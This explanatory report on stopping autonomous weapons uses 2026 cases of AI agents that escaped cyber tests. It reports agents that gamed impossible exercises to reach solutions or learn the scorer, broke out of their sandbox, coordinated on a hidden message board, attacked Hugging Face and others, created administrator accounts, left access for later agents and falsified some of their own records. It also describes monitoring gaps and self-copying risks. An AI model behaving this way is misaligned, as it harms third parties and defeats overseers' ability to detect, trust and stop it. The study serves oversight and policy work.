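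RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyber-attack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives were responsible. Knowing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need for the international response. After a ceasefire, a government might have only hours to decide whether the other side had deliberately caused a blackout or an agent released earlier and forgotten was responsible.

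### When the weights get out

When a state sends a copy of an agent's weights into an enemy's network, the enemy may capture it. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone could rebuild a complete agent from its weights alone, without the original software or computers. The new owner would have to write the surrounding software, but that is much cheaper than training a model. The new owner could also train the model further to remove its restrictions, including any obedience to the first owner's stop orders.

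A leak of this kind would be harder to repair than the loss of EternalBlue, which used a single flaw that Microsoft could fix. No patch exists for a model that can look for new flaws, and a government can't delete a file from computers whose owners want to keep it. A company that deliberately publishes the weights of a capable model has the same problem, because taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies that people have already made.

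A leaked model loses its advantage as defenders get better ones, but it keeps its abilities and becomes cheaper to run each year. The existence of better models does little to protect a hospital that hasn't updated its computers.

Keeping the weights in the state's own data centre is the more reliable precaution, and their size makes it feasible. If the data centre lets only 5 gigabytes of data leave each day, a thief needs 160 days to take an 800-gigabyte model. A state that runs its agent this way can stop the attack by turning off its own machines, although the enemy can also stop it by cutting the connection.

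## What the AI agents that left their tests in 2026 showed about stopping one

In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Their developers or outside testers were measuring how well the agents could break into computers, and nobody had ordered those attacks. None of the agents described here was a weapon, but the incidents are useful evidence about recall because they show how long it took people to notice that a capable agent had exceeded its limits, work out whose it was and stop it.

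### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber-attacks because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without Internet access, in a sealed environment on computers that OpenAI controlled.

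OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the attack partly to exercises that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Instead of solving the exercises, the agents looked for ways to cheat. They began exchanging messages through a shared software store, found a way onto the Internet, and searched Hugging Face for material about the test.

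According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators had to use other AI agents to read much of them. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the totals are approximate.

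The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine on the afternoon of 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of the company's machines. They also took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Had taken control of OpenAI's shared software store the day before | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
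| 5 July | Had overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the Internet again just after midnight | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intruder early in the week of 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the test |
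| 20 July | | OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers and told Hugging Face |
| 23 July | | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models |
| 29 July | One more version was still running | OpenAI found it and shut it down |

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the Internet without permission. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym test, saw that agents were using the software store to communicate, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

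OpenAI responded more strongly on 5 July, but still incompletely. It withdrew the agents' passwords and blocked the weakness they had used to take control of the store. But the managers responsible for such incidents did not realise how important the message board was and let the tests restart. New agents then found another weakness in the rebuilt store. Blocking the first weakness had delayed the agents by about two days, but leaving the tests switched off would have prevented the attack.

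So the monitoring tools worked on both occasions, and people's judgment of the findings caused the delay. The decision in June may have looked reasonable, because the agents had not yet damaged anyone else's systems and the researchers would have lost their results if they had stopped the run.

### Working out whose agents they were

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company removed the intruder, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it.

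OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed its agents' role only well after the threat was over and the FBI had learned of it.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in because the agents then attacked OpenAI itself. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. The companies needed both sets of evidence to identify the attacker, which they did nine days after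 the break-in.

The motive was harder to establish. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from which the company concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had the agents' written reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but a government trying to judge the intention behind a blackout would, like Hugging Face, have only the traces on its own machines unless the attacker handed over the rest.

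Even the attacker's records might need checking. About 7 percent of the records that METR examined contained passages the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitoring systems use. A state that wants to show an enemy what its agent did should therefore keep a log the agent cannot alter.

### Switching the agents off

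The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring, and created a new administrator account. But once the staff decided to act, they could end the agents' programs from outside, without having to get an order through to the models or rely on the models to obey it.

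Many of the agents' runs had ended early a week before, on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know, and this may have weakened the attack. Nobody at OpenAI was yet trying to stop an attack on Hugging Face. Activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July, but Hugging Face's defenders were also responding by then, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to them and how much to the runs ending.

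Ending the programs did not remove what they had left behind. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. By the next day OpenAI had deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It then had to rebuild the affected systems. A military agent could leave similar keys and code in an enemy's network, where another agent or another country might find them after the first agent had stopped.

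OpenAI also had trouble finding every running version of its own model, although all of them were on computers the company controlled. It found the last one ten days after the alert. That version was receiving little traffic, which probably made it easier to miss.

OpenAI's report does not describe any copy of either model running outside the company's control. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines. On Hugging Face's machines, they also left a small program that fetched instructions and sent back results. Without the agents, that program had no new instructions. Hugging Face still had to remove it, but did not have to stop an AI model running on its own machines.

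### Anthropic, Medicare and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Anthropic had told the models that they had no Internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of the break-ins.

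An AI agent also reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table compares the dates.

| Incident | First access in 2026 | Developer finds out | Developer tells the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three |
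| Australian Medicare portal, as reported | 18 June | August | 10 September |

Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. In the Medicare case, the government found out 12 weeks after the access, and at least ten days after the developer did. A victim that finds out late has less time to change its passwords and look for whatever the agent left behind. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so a victim may not find out unless someone tells it.

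In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package in the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The registry's security system removed it automatically after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about the attack. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, and the model had used passwords stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's network. Removing the package prevented new downloads but could not undo the damage already done.

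The three Claude models also behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. A weapon would also need a different kind of restraint, because it has to attack real systems and would have to recognise when it had reached the wrong one.

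The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That hour leaves out the time before anyone noticed, so it is comparable to OpenAI's five and a half hours but not to the nine days or 12 weeks. AISI had run the test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

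Scientific American reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included sending people malicious files and leaving behind accounts that later agents could use. The Institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It had given the agents Internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could use that access for, which the Institute considers a possible cause of the actions.

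### The same delays in a war

A government that has agreed to a ceasefire does not lose the weeks that developers lost before they noticed anything, but it still needs time to act. If the state in the example started at six in the morning and took as long as OpenAI did after the alert on 19 July, the agent in the power grid would keep attacking until after half past eleven. A state could shorten this delay by preparing during the negotiations. It would also need a complete list of the agents it had released, because a forgotten version that turned up ten days later could end the ceasefire.

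The owner of an agent that attacks the wrong target has to notice the mistake before it can stop the agent. The agents at Hugging Face gained wide access in about the time that the agent in the example spends in the grid before the ceasefire. OpenAI found out more than a week later. A military owner would probably watch its agent more closely than OpenAI watched a test that it believed to be sealed, but it would also find mistakes harder to spot. In a sealed test, any contact with an outside company is a sign that something is wrong. A cyber weapon is supposed to break into other people's machines, so its owner has to notice that it is breaking into a hospital's network instead of the army's.

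Delays in responding are harmful because agents work quickly. If the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed were spread evenly over three days, the agents took about four a minute. At that pace, they would take more than 1,300 further actions during a delay of five and a half hours.

The biggest difference is that the developers and testers controlled the computers these agents ran on, while the owner of an agent running on captured machines does not control them. None of these agents is known to have kept itself running on captured machines, and Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out of any of its tests. An owner without control of the machines would have to rely on the agent obeying a stop order, and the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a model would.

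A state may also want to keep its weapon hidden. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. A state at war would try to keep its servers' names out of the victim's logs, and would not contact the victim to compare passwords. The victim might learn that an AI agent had attacked it but never learn whose it was, so it would not know whom to ask to switch it off. After a ceasefire, the state could not help without admitting to the attack.

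The victim can at least prepare to investigate without help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A power company would need to have such a model ready before an attack, especially if engineers have to disconnect its network from the Internet.

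Some of the developers' safeguards could carry over to weapons. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions for its public coding agent cut the tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems to less than 1 percent of the level in its tests. A state could similarly instruct a cyber weapon to stay within its assigned targets, but it could not use filters that block all cyber-attacks, because they would also block the mission. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when the exercise was hard and they had longer to work on it, so a state could also avoid assigning impossible tasks or let the agent give up.

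Deciding to stop may be harder in war than it was at OpenAI. Stopping the agents on 27 June would have meant losing some test results. Stopping a weapon in the middle of a battle might make the attack fail, and the officer who sees the alert at night may not have the authority to call off an operation that a general ordered. OpenAI now plans to define in advance which kinds of behaviour its staff must report to their superiors and who can decide to shut agents down. A state could settle the same questions before it releases a weapon.

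## What the law of war and national rules require

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. The protocol does not specify whether a weapon must have a means of recall, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty implies one. American and British policies go further in some respects, but both governments were reconsidering them in 2026.

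### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Four provisions of the protocol bear on recall.

| Provision | What it requires | How it bears on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | Reviewers can ask how the weapon stops |
| Article 51(4) | No indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires | A weapon that nobody can stop needs some other limit |
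| Article 57(2)(a) | Planners must do everything feasible to verify targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians | A recallable weapon may be the required choice if one is available |
| Article 57(2)(b) | The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive | The duty continues after the attack has begun |

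Article 57(2)(b) protects civilians, so a ceasefire does not trigger it. An army fuel truck is still a military target after a ceasefire begins, and the duty not to attack it comes from the ceasefire agreement. Under Article 38 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, governments must notify their troops of an armistice in good time, and fighting stops immediately or on the agreed date. If one side seriously violates the armistice, Article 40 lets the other side end it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once.

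Article 41 is more lenient when private persons break an armistice on their own initiative, since the injured side may then demand only punishment and compensation. The army that owns the forty drones could hardly use that excuse, because the drones would be doing what it had programmed them to do, and it would have chosen to launch weapons that it might be unable to notify.

### States outside the protocol

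More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, but they are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

A 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to cancel an unlawful attack bind every state. But its version of the duty to cancel requires only that the attacker do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, words that Article 57(2)(b) does not contain. The American government accepts that customary law protects civilians from deliberate and disproportionate attacks, but has criticised the study's methods.

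It is less clear whether customary international law requires states to review new weapons. The United States has done so since 1974 as its own policy, and now wants some reviews done faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 gives lawyers 10 days to review counter-drone weapons after receiving the necessary information. That may be enough time to review a gun that a crew aims at a drone, but it would be very little time to examine how an autonomous interceptor behaves when it loses its communications link.

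### Whether the duty to cancel requires a means of recall

An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, but nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. The crew meets its duties by checking the target before it fires. Some weapons that cannot be recalled fly for much longer. The United States fired almost 300 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iraq in 1991. Their flights could last more than an hour, and nobody could redirect them after launch.

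When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On this reading, Article 57(2)(b) governs what people must do if they can stop an attack, but does not oblige anyone to build a weapon they can stop. The rules on mines support this view, because states wrote self-destruction and self-deactivation into them, which they would hardly have needed to do if the general law already required such features.

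Other lawyers reply that this reading lets a state avoid the duty by building a weapon without a radio. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately giving up all control at launch. They also reject the comparison with a shell. A human chooses a shell's target before the crew fires, and little can change during a flight of about a minute. An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, so nobody has checked the particular truck it hits.

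The launching officer's duties depend on what counts as the attack. If the attack lasts from launch until the drone has struck or stopped, the officer has a duty to cancel it throughout the flight. If each strike is a separate attack, no human decides on any of them, and the duties of the people who "plan or decide upon an attack" are difficult to apply except at launch. The missing radio matters under both readings, because the choice of weapon is one of the precautions in Article 57(2)(a).

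In 2021 the Red Cross recommended new binding rules for autonomous weapons, including measures to ensure effective supervision and timely deactivation. This supports recall as a policy, but it also suggests that the Red Cross did not think existing law was clear enough.

### A drone that searches for two hours

Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for army trucks on a road that reconnaissance has just shown to be free of civilians. Each minute, there is a 0.5 percent chance that a civilian vehicle will arrive that the drone would mistake for an army truck. If the drone finds no real target first, the risk grows as follows.

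| Time until the weapon strikes or stops | Chance that such a vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 minute, as with a shell | 0.5% |
| 20 minutes | 9.5% |
| 2 hours | 45% |

The commander's check before launch is good evidence of conditions over the next minute but much weaker for the next two hours. So the comparison with a shell fails for this drone, even though neither weapon can be recalled.

A timer can sometimes protect civilians better than recall. If someone noticed the civilian vehicle and got a stop order through in half of these cases, the risk over two hours would fall to about 23 percent. A 20-minute timer with no link would reduce it to 9.5 percent, although the drone would have much less time to find its target. A lawyer reviewing the weapon would have to compare the available precautions and could reasonably prefer the timer.

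Judgement before launch works better for some targets than for others. According to Klare, Israel's Harpy drone can circle for several hours looking for enemy radars. An air-defence radar sends out a recognisable signal, and few civilian objects resemble one. But the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a hospital during the flight, so even a correctly identified target might become unlawful to attack.

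The law is probably more lenient when a weapon's communications link fails than when the weapon never had one. An owner who sends a stop order on every available channel has done what is feasible, but a commander who expected heavy jamming should have prepared for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists a lost link among the risks that could put an army in breach of the duty to cancel an attack. It proposes setting limits on area, time and target type before launch.

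Article 57 does not explicitly require every weapon to have a radio link. But if a weapon spends two hours choosing among trucks near a road that civilians use, it is hard to see how a commander could comply without a radio link, a much shorter search or someone watching the road.

### When self-spreading software is an attack

Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". By this definition, a program counts as an attack if it makes a generator tear itself apart or kills patients by cutting off a hospital's power, but not if it only spies.

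Lawyers disagree about whether software that disables computers without physically breaking them counts as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought loss of function could count as damage if someone had to replace physical parts to restore it. Some also included cases in which the owner had to reinstall the operating system. The Red Cross has a broader definition, which includes an operation designed to disable a computer or network. On the narrowest view, a program that wiped thousands of civilian PCs would not be an attack, so neither Article 51(4) nor the duty to cancel would apply to it.

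A self-spreading program that counts as an attack is not indiscriminate merely because it spreads. Stuxnet spread beyond its target, but its makers had limited its harmful effects. NotPetya, which destroyed data on almost any computer it could reach, is a much clearer example of the indiscriminate attacks that Article 51(4) forbids.

The agent in the power grid is harder to classify. A grid can be a lawful target if it supplies the army, but it also supplies homes and hospitals, so the commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Nobody can seriously estimate that harm if the agent invents its own methods and may keep working for months. This is a stronger legal objection to releasing the agent than its lack of a stop function, although a reliable stop function would make the harm easier to estimate by limiting how long the agent could run.

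### Copies that act after a recall

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, warns that an AI agent may copy itself onto other machines, including captured ones, and that the copies may keep acting after the owner recalls or destroys the original. It adds that a copy made after the Article 36 review would escape that review.

The warning about recall is sound, because the duty to cancel applies to the attack, and the attack continues as long as any copy does. The point about the review is weaker for exact copies, which are not new weapons and, like shells from a production line, don't each need a review. Lawyers would still have to review the original weapon's ability to copy itself. If copies change as they spread, or run in different software that leaves out their restrictions, they are no longer the weapon the lawyers approved.

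The paper proposes that an army register every copy of an agent and decide before the mission how many generations the agent may create. Special hardware would hold each copy's credentials and stop the copy when the army revoked them. These controls could work on the army's own machines, but an enemy's computers would lack the hardware, and an agent running there might not register its copies.

### Who answers for damage in neutral states

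A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when a weapon's software chooses the target. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. Article 4 covers a state's own organs, such as its army, and Article 8 covers groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

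Article 30 comes close to a duty of recall because it requires a state to stop a continuing wrongful act. If a state's agent is unlawfully damaging a neutral country's hospitals, the state must end the damage and, under Article 31, make full reparation. Article 23 excuses a state when events beyond its control make it impossible to comply. But this excuse does not apply if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk, and a government that knowingly released an agent it could not recall has probably done both.

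The neutral country would first have to show that the damage was wrongful. The Hague rules of 1907 make neutral territory inviolable, but lawyers disagree about whether software that spreads there by accident breaks this rule, particularly if its makers could not have foreseen the spread. An earlier accident suggests that a state should at least pay for the damage. In April 1944 American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German target and killed about 40 people, and the United States compensated Switzerland.

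The Swiss could see whose aircraft had bombed them, but a country whose hospital computers have been disabled may need months to identify the attacker, and the attacker can deny responsibility. Russia denies that it released NotPetya and has not compensated the companies in other countries that lost money.

### American rules

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is more explicit than the treaty about stopping a weapon. It requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or consult an operator. It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the system's functions on and off. But a drone could meet the first requirement by ending its own attack, so that requirement doesn't demand a link to the operator that works throughout the flight.

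The first version of the directive, from 2012, dealt with lost links more directly. It barred drones that need an operator to choose their targets from choosing new ones when they lose contact. Transformer notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Most new types must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews in urgent cases. Because the directive excludes cyber capabilities, none of this applies to the agent in the power grid.

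A broader principle does apply to it. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO adopted similar wording in 2021. The principle fits an agent that strays into a hospital's network better than it fits the drones after the ceasefire, because the drones would be doing what their owner intended when it launched them.

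The Pentagon does not always follow its AI guidelines closely. In October 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the survey covered six tenets from a 2021 memo. The tenets grew out of the ethical principles but are not binding. Most project teams had taken at least first steps to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which is necessary for a timely recall. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

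The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and in November *Law at the Speed of AI* found no public evidence of an update. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the update could bring a major change (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the new directive applies that definition to weapons, it could strengthen the case for a stop function.

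### British policy

Britain is bound by both Article 36 and Article 57, and its defence ministry reviews new weapons. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits in advance. A drone with no receiver could therefore comply if its commander had restricted its area and flight time tightly enough.

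According to Semafor, British officials were considering in June 2026 whether to drop the country's rule that humans must always choose targets. Without that rule, Britain would still have a duty to cancel unlawful attacks. It would also need a stop function more, because its weapons would attack more targets that no human had checked before launch. Other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

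### Who holds the switch

A company that supplies the AI in a state's weapons may want a say in how the state uses it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, in part because it did not consider them reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier limiting what its forces could do. A supplier can influence a military model in several ways, but only some of them could stop an attack.

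| The supplier's means | What it does | Could it stop an attack in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid certain uses | Only if the military complies |
| Training | Makes the model refuse some requests | Perhaps, but nobody can be sure when it will refuse |
| Updates | Change the model's behaviour | Only after the customer installs them |
| Hosting | Runs the model on the supplier's computers | Yes, for the model, but not for separate software on a drone |

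There is a good military argument against letting a company control the off switch. A commander may lose troops if a model stops working in the middle of an operation, and an enemy could threaten the company or steal its access. The state is also legally responsible for the attack, no matter who can stop it. Ukraine faced this dependence on a supplier in 2022, when Elon Musk refused its request to turn on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

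A company has a better case for refusing a use in advance than for interrupting it once it has begun. The company knows its model's weaknesses, and a government that learns of the refusal before a war can look for another supplier. Transformer reported that Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved against Anthropic. OpenAI ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and said it would enforce this by keeping its models in data centres and off "edge devices" such as drones. The reasoning is that an autonomous weapon needs a model on board, because the enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

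Transformer reports that Anthropic rejects this reasoning because battlefield networks can connect drones to distant data centres. Switching off a model in a data centre would not recall a drone that can finish its attack without the model. OpenAI's condition also does not settle who may switch the model off. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, reportedly told his staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

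The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum treats a supplier's power to stop a system as a danger to troops, but it does not bar the government from keeping its own stop function.

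On 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two statutes, and the dispute went to court. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled for the company on one of the statutes and issued a permanent injunction. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the order was invalid under that statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, whereas the other, FASCSA, covers the risk from "any person".

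On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order under FASCSA by two votes to one. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recount that the court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought this fear reasonable and did not require hostile intent, which the dissenting judge would have required.

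Under this ruling, the Pentagon can treat a supplier as a risk because of how it trained a model, even if the supplier cannot turn the model off. That could discourage companies from building refusals into their models, including refusals that might keep an agent away from a hospital. The case concerned whom the Pentagon may exclude from its contracts, and the judges did not decide whether a weapon needs a stop function.

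On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

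## The negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty

A treaty could settle whether a weapon that chooses its own targets must have a means of recall, which existing law leaves open. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the CCW, the convention that also contains the rules on mines. They held three annual meetings and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 governments asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

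### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, would prohibit using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This rule adds little to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. It would probably rule out a drone that recharges from a solar panel and has no geographic boundary, but it would not rule out a drone that nobody can recall if its owner has confined it to an empty stretch of road for an hour.

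Under another clause, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a weapon needs only one of these two features.

| Design | Does it satisfy the clause? | What it does after a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| A link but no timer | Yes | Stops if the order gets through |
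| A timer but no link | Yes | Continues until the timer runs out |
| Both | Yes | Stops on the order, or later on the timer |
| Neither | No | Continues until it strikes, crashes or breaks down |

The clause sets no maximum time. If the 100 drones in the example had 24-hour timers and no receivers, they would satisfy the clause, although 40 would still be live at the ceasefire after 12 hours. If the same proportion struck or crashed in the next 12 hours as in the first 12, another 24 would do so before the timers disabled the last 16. The clause also sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the rules on scattered anti-personnel mines.

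A torpedo or a mine in deep water can hardly receive a radio message, and a short timer can protect civilians better than an order that may not get through. These are good reasons not to require a link in every weapon, but they apply mainly to weapons that act for minutes or in places without civilians. Negotiators could accept a timer alone for those weapons and require both a timer and a link for a drone that searches a road for hours.

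Under the draft, states should also restrict how long a weapon operates, what area it covers, which types of target it attacks and how many times it attacks. The draft gives no figures. A further clause would keep the system from "significantly" changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. If a drone learned to treat vans as trucks, its owner could call the change minor.

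### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two drafts of the group's report, from 7 July and 3 September, before the final version.

When the week began, the draft still had most of the December clauses. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a speech to the meeting on 1 September, described a paragraph on human control that included limits on time and space and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The paragraph also allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.

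Governments then argued over how much control that paragraph should require. One proposal would have had humans "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon, which comes close to requiring a means of recall. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel preferred the phrase "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control", because some might read the older phrase as requiring continuous supervision.

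Singapore's example is a good reason to exempt air defence, but not a drone that searches for two hours. The negotiators still chose the looser approach. Italy later said that under the adopted text, humans exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". By that description, setting a timer before launch could count as control.

Participants also disagreed about whether all the measures were required or whether states could choose among them. The Red Cross said every autonomous weapon needed all of them and that they were already a minimum. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The Red Cross also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time, and that parts of it required only that a user be able to impose a limit, not that the user impose one.

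The debates before and after the adoption show what happened to each clause.

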